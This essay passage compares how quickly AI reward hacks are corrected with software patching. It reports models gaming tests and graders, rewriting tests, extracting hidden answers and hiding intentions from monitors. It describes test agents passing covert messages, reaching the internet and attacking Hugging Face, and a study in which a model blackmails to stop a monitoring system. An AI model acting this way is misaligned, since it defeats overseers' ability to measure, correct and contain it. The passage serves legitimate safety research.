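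SWE-bench Verified still had many flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that were missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and others checked for extra features that the description didn't include.

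That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score had reached 80.9%, up six points in six months, so there was little room left to measure progress.

Some of that progress probably came from memorization. The problems come from public code, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or the original programmer's fix. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the recent rise in the best score, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

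The audit was also poorly designed to find tests that accept wrong answers, which are the flaws that matter most for reward hacking. OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so it mostly looked at tests that were too strict. A test that accepts a wrong answer makes a problem easier to pass, so that problem was less likely to be in the sample. Wang, Pradel and Liu had already found such tests in 2025, when some AI-written fixes passed the benchmark but failed the project's full tests. The date of discovery therefore depends on which flaw is meant.

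OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Engineers judged 249 of its 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200.

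The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers' main complaint about roughly 69 of the 249 broken tasks was that the tests were too weak, which makes a task easier. The other 180 had faults that should generally make a task harder or unfair. A model that failed all 180 could score at most 75%, so the best model must have passed at least 36 of them. It might have guessed the missing requirements or found the answers. Rogero cites a review by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, in which an AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro.

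OpenAI thinks better models have made such flaws easier to find, because they can inspect tests and failed attempts in far more detail than was practical for people. This may be why the second audit came sooner. However, finding the flaws did not produce a sound replacement for SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks.

### Cheating on METR's tests

In June 2025, METR reported that o3 had reward-hacked in 0.7% of attempts on one large set of tasks. On a harder set, RE-Bench, the rate was more than 43 times higher, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every attempt. One possible reason for the higher rate is that o3 could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench. Because its scores don't feed into training, METR interpreted the cheating as a habit o3 had picked up from rewards in training.

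Those rates may be too low. METR looked for cheating by checking for unusually high scores and by having another model read the attempts. To compare the two methods, it tried both on results from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first found three cases and the second found four, including two that the first had also found. The capture-recapture formula, which is used to estimate fish populations, estimates a total of six cases, of which METR had found five, though these numbers are very small.

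About a year later, METR (2026) tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

The cheating also made METR's measurements of time horizon unreliable. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

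| How METR treats attempts that involve cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. Counting cheating as failure stops it from inflating the score, but also treats a model that could have solved the task honestly as if it couldn't.

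The general problem that METR described in June 2025 was still there 386 days later, so any correction lag for this kind of cheating is at least that long. Analysts would treat it as an open case, like a machine still unpatched at the end of a study. These results don't show that a particular flaw lasted that long, because the models and tasks differed and developers may have fixed many individual hacks between the two reports.

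### From the first message to the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Some tasks are impossible because nobody can exploit the flaw in the required way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed with one another during the incident.

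The agents were meant to work alone and without internet access, but they had been exchanging messages through an internal store of software packages since May, when other models were in training. The dates below come from that account, OpenAI's longer technical report, and its announcement of a training pause.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 0 |
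| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time a team at OpenAI notices | 14 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the activity, but they let the test continue | 46 |
| 5 July | Staff take the package store offline and begin repairs | 54 |
| 8 July | Agents find a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet | 57 |
| 11 July | The main attack on Hugging Face begins | 60 |
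| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to the attack | 69 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 98 |

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents 9 days after the main attack began. The pause was announced 29 days after that, though it may have started earlier. OpenAI also needed help making the connection from the victim, Hugging Face, which had disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face that day whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were responsible.

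Better detection alone would not have prevented the attack. One team had seen the agents' messages and internet access in late May, and the staff who handled the June alert had traced it to the test. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp how important the messages were, even during the July repairs. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause work automatically if a problem stays unresolved. The automatic pause looks more valuable than the faster alert, because if it had applied on 27 June, the test would have stopped two weeks before the main attack.

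The repairs of 5 and 6 July lasted only until 8 July, a day after testing resumed. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about and removed the old messages, but it had not changed the model that caused most of the trouble. That model had been in training while agents could reach the internet and exchange messages. OpenAI later searched the reasoning its models had written during training and found that complex cheating had become more common during a run that contributed to this model. Training had reinforced the behaviour, and repairing the package store did not undo that.

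Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and roughly 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read about a version of the test that also checked how an agent got its answer, and they spent days looking for a way to fool that check.

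OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing, and a search for suspiciously high scores might have missed it. The attack also suggests that a published defence can influence agents even where nobody has installed it, in this case by making them try much harder to cheat.

### Comparing the dates

The table below puts these cases on the same clock. The Hugging Face incident has two rows because the first repair failed.

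| Case | Flaw entered | First exploited | Noticed | Corrected | Correction took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Unknown | Unknown, but users met it from 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | Model withdrawn from 28 April; reward unknown | 29 April 2025 for most or all users |
| "Nerdy" reward model | Unknown | Unknown | By 29 April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Unknown | 2025 for some flaws, February 2026 for the audit | Not repaired; OpenAI dropped it in February 2026 | Unknown |
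| SWE-bench Pro | Unknown | Unknown | By July 2026 | Not repaired; OpenAI withdrew its support in July 2026 | Unknown |
| Cheating on METR's tests | Unknown | Unknown | By June 2025 | Unknown | Not by 26 June 2026 |
| OpenAI's package store, first time | Unknown | 12 May 2026 | About 26 May 2026 | 5–6 July 2026 | Failed by 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI's package store, second time | Unknown | 8 July 2026 | 19 July 2026 | Containment from 20 July 2026 | Unknown |

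Only the GPT-4o case has dates for both the start and end of the lag, and its start date is the release rather than the first exploitation in training. Its five-day lag should not be treated as typical for AI, because that would ignore the incomplete cases, the same mistake as timing only the patches that organisations have finished installing.

The benchmark rows also have no clear end date, because other people may continue to quote a benchmark's scores after OpenAI stops using it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", which should help readers who look there.

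The table includes only cases that somebody noticed and published, which could make the lags look too short or too long. It omits hacks that nobody has noticed, just as zero-day counts omit undetected attacks, and the lags for those hacks may be very long. Developers also fix many small flaws during training without announcing it, and some of those repairs may take only hours. OpenAI says it has invested heavily in finding and patching reward hacks, but it doesn't give a dated list.

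Most of the dates come from OpenAI, which makes it hard to compare developers. A company that publishes a detailed account of its failures can look worse than one that publishes nothing. Outside investigators provide only a partial check. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises. To read more than a thousand long transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators again when they made some of their editing and redaction decisions.

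A catalogue of proxy flaws, like KEV, would make the record easier to analyse. The AI Incident Database has an entry on the Hugging Face attack that collects the companies' statements and news reports, but one incident can involve several flaws. This one involved impossible tasks, a leaky package store and a model that had learned to cheat, and each could be fixed on a different date. The catalogue would need a separate entry for each flaw, with evidence of when a model first exploited it and a test showing that the repair worked.

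### Testing whether a repair works

Researchers have tested several ways to stop reward hacking after they find it, though they mostly measure how often it comes back, not how long the repair takes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could check their results against a stronger reward model, but developers of today's chatbots often have no comparable model to check against.

The easiest repair is to ask the model not to cheat. METR tried this on a task where o3 planned a hack in 80% of attempts, running each version of the instructions 20 times.

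| Added instruction | Attempts with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help scientists fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With only 20 attempts per row, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The test can't rule out a modest effect, but none of the instructions came close to solving the problem.

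Closing a particular route generally works better, but models may look for another. Rogero describes how the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models tried to block certain actions on GitHub, where agents could find the original fixes for their programming tasks. The agents tried other commands to get around the block, much as attackers do with an incomplete patch.

Developers can also train a model against hacking by lowering its reward whenever a monitor detects a hack. METR warns that this also rewards hacks that the monitor misses. Suppose the monitor catches obvious hacks in 8% of a model's answers but misses subtle ones in another 2%. Training removes the obvious hacks, but half of them reappear in subtle forms. The true rate of hacking has then fallen only from 10% to 6%, but the monitor detects none, so overseers would think the repair had worked much better than it did.

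In experiments cited by Rogero, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning could learn to hide their intentions while still hacking. METR therefore suggests using the monitor to find the hack and then correcting the scoring program, without penalizing the model for what the monitor detects. This is slower, because someone has to understand each hack and repair the scoring program, but it keeps the monitor useful for checking whether the repair worked.

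Anthropic has tried to limit the damage from hacks that developers fail to prevent. Its researchers found that a model that learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Ordinary training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The researchers had more success with inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. This leaves the faulty proxy unrepaired and the model still hacks, but because it isn't disobeying instructions, it seems less likely to learn disobedience as a general habit. Rogero reports that researchers don't fully understand why this works and have found gaps in it.

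Some repairs change the software around a model rather than the model itself, and these can take effect much sooner than retraining. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found its unreleased models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. But OpenAI had removed some safeguards from its tests to measure what the models could do, so it can't keep every safeguard on during those tests.

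A test may also find no further hacking because it is too easy. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes hacked on harder versions. So developers should check a repair on tasks the model can barely solve or can't solve, as well as on the task where they found the hack.

METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous behaviour. METR might worry more about a later model that cheated much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Outside evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether it had, and they don't normally get that access when they test a model before release.

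## Where the software comparison fails for AI proxies

Only some reward hacks closely resemble software vulnerabilities. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes agents that get around a task through a bug in the training environment from agents that obey scoring rules that reward the wrong thing. Developers can patch an environment bug much as they would a bug in any other program, but if the scoring rules are wrong, they have to change what they reward. The boundary is fuzzy, according to the paper, because the environment and the rules define the task together.

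The comparison between proxy repair and patching is therefore most plausible for environment bugs. Even for these bugs, an AI developer has some advantages and some problems that a software vendor doesn't have when patching.

### Control over copies and training

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can replace every copy, so no flawed copies need to stay in use. This is probably the best reason to expect proxy repair to go better than software patching. But it doesn't help with models that people have downloaded, or with flaws that have already spread to later models, as the habit of mentioning goblins did at OpenAI.

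Developers can also stop a training run or go back to a saved copy, whereas software vendors can't pause their attackers. How much this helps depends on what the developers do next. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding models could rewrite the tests that graded them. For roughly the first ten steps of training, the models often tried this and failed, because their own solutions couldn't pass the tests they had written. They then switched to solving the problems honestly, but from about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully.

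A copy of the model saved at step 20 would have looked honest. But if developers had resumed training from it with the same tests, it would probably have learned to cheat again. Overseers can go back to an earlier copy to gain time, but they still have to repair the grader.

### Whether fixing the grader fixes the model

A software vendor can patch a flaw without changing the attacker, because the attacker isn't part of its product. In reinforcement learning, the model that found the exploit is the product, so the developer has to fix both the grader and whatever the model learned from it. The developer can at least retrain the model, while a software vendor has no such control over attackers.

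Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models became misaligned in other ways after learning to reward hack. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which anyone can download. They made the tests for 103 coding problems wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The model's instructions included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. In other runs, they patched all of these loopholes.

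After training, Jose and Stastny gave the models three kinds of test. In one, an automated auditor put the model through 101 scenarios designed to bring out bad behaviour. In another, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a monitoring system. In the third, it could frame a colleague for breaking the law. They combined the results into a misalignment score, on which higher is worse.

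| Training | Learned to hack? | Misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable tests | Yes | Clear rise, with scores of 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Exploitable tests, with instructions that hacking is acceptable | Yes | Similar to models that never learned to hack |
| Patched tests | No | No comparable rise |
| Exploitable tests, after training on documents that approve of hacking | Yes | Scores of 0.37 to 0.55 |

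After one pass through the problems, the models in the first row hacked in almost every attempt. The second row covers inoculation prompting, which prevented most of the wider harm.

The last row shows why overseers checking a repair can't rely on a model's stated views to tell what it has learned. The documents described reward hacking as a way to help developers find and patch vulnerabilities. After training on about 56,000 of them, the model expressed approval of reward hacking when asked and maintained that position in debates. Yet it became more misaligned than models that weren't trained on the documents. Some of this misalignment appeared before any reinforcement learning, mainly on the blackmail test, but the model was still more misaligned than the others when Jose and Stastny excluded that test.

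This experiment used only one model, gave it unsolvable problems and hints about how to cheat, and had only four or five runs of each kind. Reward hacking can clearly spread into other bad behaviour, but it doesn't always, and other attempts have had weaker results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's finding with other downloadable models. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* reports that their models consistently learned to hack but became misaligned only in some cases. That paper's own experiment used only reinforcement learning and found no extreme misalignment. Golechha and colleagues also saw no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, but there was so little misalignment to prevent that their test could hardly have detected one.

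The patched runs show that a sound grader prevents the problem if developers use it from the start, but not that fixing a grader midway through training undoes what the model has already learned. The closest evidence on that comes from *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026), which trained a smaller model on example answers instead of rewards. Half of the examples were bad medical advice, and the model then gave misaligned answers to 28.5% of a set of mostly unrelated questions.

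Epifano tried two ways of repairing the training data before training a fresh copy. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers cut the misaligned share only to 26.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Correcting the same answers instead cut it to 19.5%. Three-quarters of the bad advice remained after the deletion, which makes its weak effect less surprising, and the experiment doesn't show what deleting all of it would do. But the same pattern appeared when he trained a model on examples of reward hacking. Deleting a quarter of those examples made almost no difference to how much the model hacked, while replacing them with honest solutions removed roughly half of the hacking that the training had added.

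He also tried repairing the model that had already learned from the bad advice, with a short round of further training.

| Further training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to the same medical questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |

This is encouraging for overseers because it suggests they don't need to find every example that did harm. However, the experiment can't show whether the extra training removed the bad tendency or only suppressed it. Epifano cites work by Jan Dubiński and colleagues in which similar repairs made a model behave well on the standard questions, but prompts that resembled the original training still set off the bad behaviour. A developer that tested only with the standard questions would think the repair had worked.

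Skill at hacking can also carry over to flaws the model has never seen. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. After training on some of the exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models hacked the remaining graders more often, whether or not they were asked to, while Alibaba's Qwen models did so only when asked. A model like GPT-OSS would therefore still be better at exploiting other graders after the one it learned to hack was fixed.

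### Repairing something nobody can specify

A patch for a memory bug makes the program follow an existing rule, which is to stay within its own memory. People use a reward model because they have no such rule for the behavior they want.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the proxy as a compressed version of what people want. A single score can't preserve every consideration that went into it, so any repair leaves some gap between the score and what people want. The survey concludes that reward hacking in large models is more than a collection of local bugs. Even a grader that works exactly as its designers intended can reward the wrong answers.

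This difference is easy to exaggerate, because software specifications are often incomplete too, and developers sometimes argue about whether a behaviour is a bug. Some AI tasks also have a clear standard of success, and for those tasks a good repair can do more than block one trick. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a model whose reward added points for correctness to points for good habits. Around step 1,302, the reward was still rising while accuracy fell, because the model could earn the habit points without answering correctly. The proposed remedy is to award the habit points only when the answer is correct.

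The table below uses invented scores and a simplified version of this remedy. A correct answer earns 1 point, a plain style 0.3 and a polished style 1.5.

| Answer | Points added together | Style points halved | Style counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| Wrong, polished | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |

Halving the style points makes the correct answer score highest again. But on questions the model can't answer, polishing a wrong answer still raises its score from 0.15 to 0.75, so the model still learns to polish wrong answers. *What Broke & Why* argues that changing the reward weights this way only moves the hack elsewhere. The new rule gives no points for polish unless the answer is correct.

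The new rule works only if someone can tell which answers are correct. That is possible for arithmetic but much harder for a letter of condolence or a business strategy. For those tasks, developers would need another proxy for correctness, and the model could exploit that proxy instead.

### Exploits that look like progress

People whose data is stolen have a reason to complain, but a reward hack raises the score that developers are trying to raise. In the example above, the only sign of trouble was falling accuracy on questions kept out of training.

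Copied solutions are even harder to spot. Developers often train coding models on real bugs from public projects, much like the problems in SWE-bench. If they forget to remove a project's later history, the model can find the real fix and copy it, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains. Better tests won't catch this, because the copied code is correct. But training then reinforces looking up the answer, just as it would reinforce working it out.

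Network intruders can also go unnoticed for months, but they usually want something, such as money or secrets, and using it may eventually expose them. When a model copies an existing fix, there may be no victim to complain until the model meets a bug that nobody has fixed before. Evaluations kept out of training can partly substitute for victims' complaints, but only for problems that somebody thought to measure.

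Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can favour the ones it misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) tests one way to avoid this, using very small models, and reports mixed results.

### Better tools on both sides

Progress in AI improves repair as well as exploitation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer using AI judges to protect its training. The developer tests each piece of code on a separate system, so the model can't carry changes from its own workspace into the grader. If the code passes, a judge reads the code and the tests for signs of cheating, and a confirmed hack earns no reward.

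Other judges compare many attempts at the same task. If every attempt fails, they check whether the task is hard or the grader is broken. They also look for nearly identical solutions that received different grades. Software vendors seldom have evidence this good, since most never see hundreds of attackers try to get past the same defense.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes similar work, including audits throughout training and deliberate attempts to find exploits in training environments. It also gives an example of how preparing a task can introduce a flaw. Developers may first apply the correct fix to check that a project builds, which can leave behind files that reveal the solution.

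In both reports, developers look for flaws throughout training and not only after something has gone wrong, which is a better process than much of the software industry has. But a stronger model in training is also better at finding flaws, while the judge may be an older model. Suppose the same judge catches 95% of the old model's hacks and 80% of the new one's. The share it misses has risen from 5% to 20%. If developers use the new model as the judge, they may get back to 95%, but the judge may then overlook the same things as the model in training.

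Unlike software vendors, who can't make attackers wait, AI developers decide when to train the stronger model, so they can improve the graders first. Whether they do so depends on how much pressure they feel from competitors.

### Does it matter that there is no attacker?

Attackers usually have aims before they find a flaw, but a model in training need not have any. *Countdown-Code* (2026) emphasises that reward hacking can emerge in otherwise well-behaved models when training optimises an imperfect reward strongly enough. People disagree about whether this difference makes computer security a bad guide to AI.

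Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for the comparison in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. He imagines a program with about 10^2,400 possible one-kilobyte inputs, 10^100 of which make it misbehave. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second would expect to wait about 10^2,291 seconds to find one of these, far longer than the age of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may find one in an afternoon. Yudkowsky says the attacker matters less here than the optimisation, meaning any process that systematically favours unusual inputs.

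He also distinguishes "ordinary paranoia" from the security mindset. A paranoid programmer hides the password file, then encrypts it, then hides the key. A programmer with the security mindset designs a system that stores only a scrambled version of the passwords, from which nobody can practically recover the originals. The system's safety then doesn't depend on how well the programmer has hidden anything.

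In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that ideas from computer security transfer badly to machine learning, because most fields aren't like security and machine learning has odd features of its own. For example, researchers can often double a model's size or swap neighbouring layers without breaking it, while similar changes would ruin a cryptographic system. More importantly, he argued, AI training involves no adversary. When a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt until it blocks almost none. Pope thinks a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time would nearly solve the problem, because the training algorithm won't change itself to defeat the method.

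Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on an attacker, so Pope's point about adversaries doesn't fully answer it. They also seem to have different percentages in mind. Pope's 99% is the share of training runs that turn out well. A grader that judges 99% of answers correctly is a different case, because training can favor the 1% it misjudges. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are bad but get the grader's top score, and no good answer scores as high. If developers generate 100 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, there is a 63% chance that it is bad, even though nobody is trying to cheat. With 1,000 answers, the chance is almost 100%.

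Real training is less extreme. Developers limit how far a model can drift from its starting point, and the starting point affects what it tries. EleutherAI found that training on exploits affected GPT-OSS and Qwen differently, which supports Pope on this point. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, though, the models kept to an honest approach for only about 15 steps before they found a cheat that worked.

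Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. He argues that the aim should be to avoid creating one, and that the possibility of one doesn't make today's research adversarial. His critics reply that training is a search for whatever scores well, so researchers have to ask what besides the intended behavior would score well. Both sides would want a developer to look for flaws in a grader before using it, but they disagree about how much damage the remaining flaws would do.

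Later writers have argued both sides. *Security Mindset*, by someone who has worked in computer security since 2000, argues that the field's lessons do apply to AI, including that a system won't have a protection nobody designed into it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* requires an AI to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every input anyone could construct. That makes the problem much easier if those inputs are mostly ordinary. The essay concedes that this doesn't deal with an AI that has long-term goals of its own and looks for the nearest strategy its scruples still allow.

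Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that a recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares relies on vague theory illustrated with parables and analogies. The complaint is fair for any analogy used in place of evidence, but it applies equally to people who cite the history of patching as a reason for optimism.

### Thirteen broken defences

Adversarial examples offer another reference class. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to protect neural networks against them. For example, changing a few pixels can make a program label a photograph of a cat as a dog. A learned reward model is a neural network, so an answer that fools it is more like an adversarial example than a memory bug.

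Defences against adversarial examples have a much worse record than software patching. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Earlier evaluations had been criticised for using weak attacks. Nearly all of these 13 had faced adaptive attacks, designed for a particular defence, but those attacks had not been good enough. Tramèr and colleagues mostly used simpler attacks built from well-known tools, though they had to study each defence separately because no single attack would have beaten them all.

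"Got past" means that they substantially reduced the accuracy a defence had claimed, though not always to zero. Most of the defences gave no protection at all. They didn't drop any defence after choosing it, so they weren't reporting only their successes. But they chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, not at random. Even if the sample had been random, 13 failures out of 13 would be consistent with up to a fifth of all defences holding up. They also say that some of the underlying techniques may still have value.

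Researchers have repeatedly broken defences against adversarial examples. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that earlier researchers defeated ten methods of detecting these inputs, then seven of nine defences from a single conference. It concludes that no defence yet combines practical robustness, guarantees and scalability.

The figures aren't directly comparable with those for software. In Li and Paxson's study, about 93% of security fixes closed the intended flaw, but each fix had to close only one, whereas these defences were said to resist every attack of a certain kind. A fairer comparison would be with memory-safe languages, which aim to remove a whole class of software flaw and have succeeded far more than any of the 13 defences.

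Reward proxies also differ from the published defences against adversarial examples in ways that help overseers. Attackers could inspect every detail of the network they were attacking, whereas a model in training usually receives only its scores. Each defence also stayed fixed while researchers looked for a weakness, but overseers can change a grader as soon as they see how a model has gamed it. One difference helps the model, which can write almost anything within whatever limit developers put on its drift from the original model, whereas an adversarial example has to stay close to a normal input.

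The closest equivalent to repeated proxy repair is adversarial training, in which developers generate inputs that fool a network, train it to handle them correctly, and repeat. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes it as the one approach that still holds up in tests. But it gets harder as models grow, doesn't protect against kinds of attack left out of the training, and reduces accuracy somewhat on normal inputs. Tramèr and colleagues add that a network trained on weak attacks won't resist stronger ones. If proxy repair has the same limits, it will work reasonably well against the hacks that overseers practise on and much less well against new ones.

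### Failures that end the record

All the software statistics come from a world that survived its software failures. After WannaCry and CrowdStrike's faulty update, people repaired the machines and wrote reports on the failures. Businesses can even treat some failures as routine. A commenter on *Security mindset and the logistic success curve* points out that a company may lose a little to fraud every year and reasonably decide that much stronger precautions aren't worth the money.

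That reasoning works because the company still exists the following year. Adler, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares their worry to landing a probe on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the real conditions until the probe arrives. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars, but it could build another probe. Yudkowsky and Soares think people might not get another attempt at controlling an AI much more capable than themselves.

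A record of past failures can't reveal the rate of failures that would destroy everyone who keeps records. If a technology has a 1% chance each year of causing such a failure in each of 1,000 worlds, about 904 worlds survive ten years. If the yearly chance is 10%, about 349 survive. Statisticians in every surviving world have the same record of ten years without a catastrophe. Some people would say that survival still favors the lower risk, here by about 2.6 to 1, though philosophers dispute whether survivors can reason this way. The dispute matters little for software, because hardly any past software flaw could have ended the record, so the world's survival is almost no evidence about flaws that could.

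Smaller failures may not give a reliable estimate of the danger from much worse ones. The estimate could be made the way engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood, by assuming that the chance of a failure being at least x times as bad as some reference failure is x^(−a), with a estimated from past cases. For a failure at least 1,000 times as bad, the chance is one in 1,000 if a is 1, and about one in 32,000 if a is 1.5. Past incidents could easily be consistent with both values. The method also works only if the worst failures are larger versions of the ordinary ones, and an AI that deliberately prevents people from correcting it would be a different kind of failure.

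None of this gives a reason to think such a failure is likely. Most known reward hacks, such as padded answers and rewritten tests, are clearly survivable, and for those the patching record is a reasonable place to start. The objection applies to systems that could do something irreversible before anyone corrects them, because even a fairly short correction lag may then be too long. Suppose a flaw has a one in 10,000 chance each day of causing irreversible harm, and overseers take 81 days to correct it, as in the earlier example of a model on the developer's own servers. The chance of such harm is 0.8% for one flaw and about 33% across 50 such flaws. If overseers corrected each flaw in eight days, the chance across all 50 would still be about 4%.

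In the MIRI dialogue, Yudkowsky argues for avoiding the race. He says nobody should rely on an operator to notice a problem and press a button in time. In his proposal, a system that discovers a new ability waits for a person's approval before using it, so that a slow response causes delay without making the system less safe. This only works if someone can recognise which abilities are new and the system can't get around the restriction. The person who approves requests may also start approving them without reading them, and a company whose competitors don't wait will be tempted to approve many abilities in advance.
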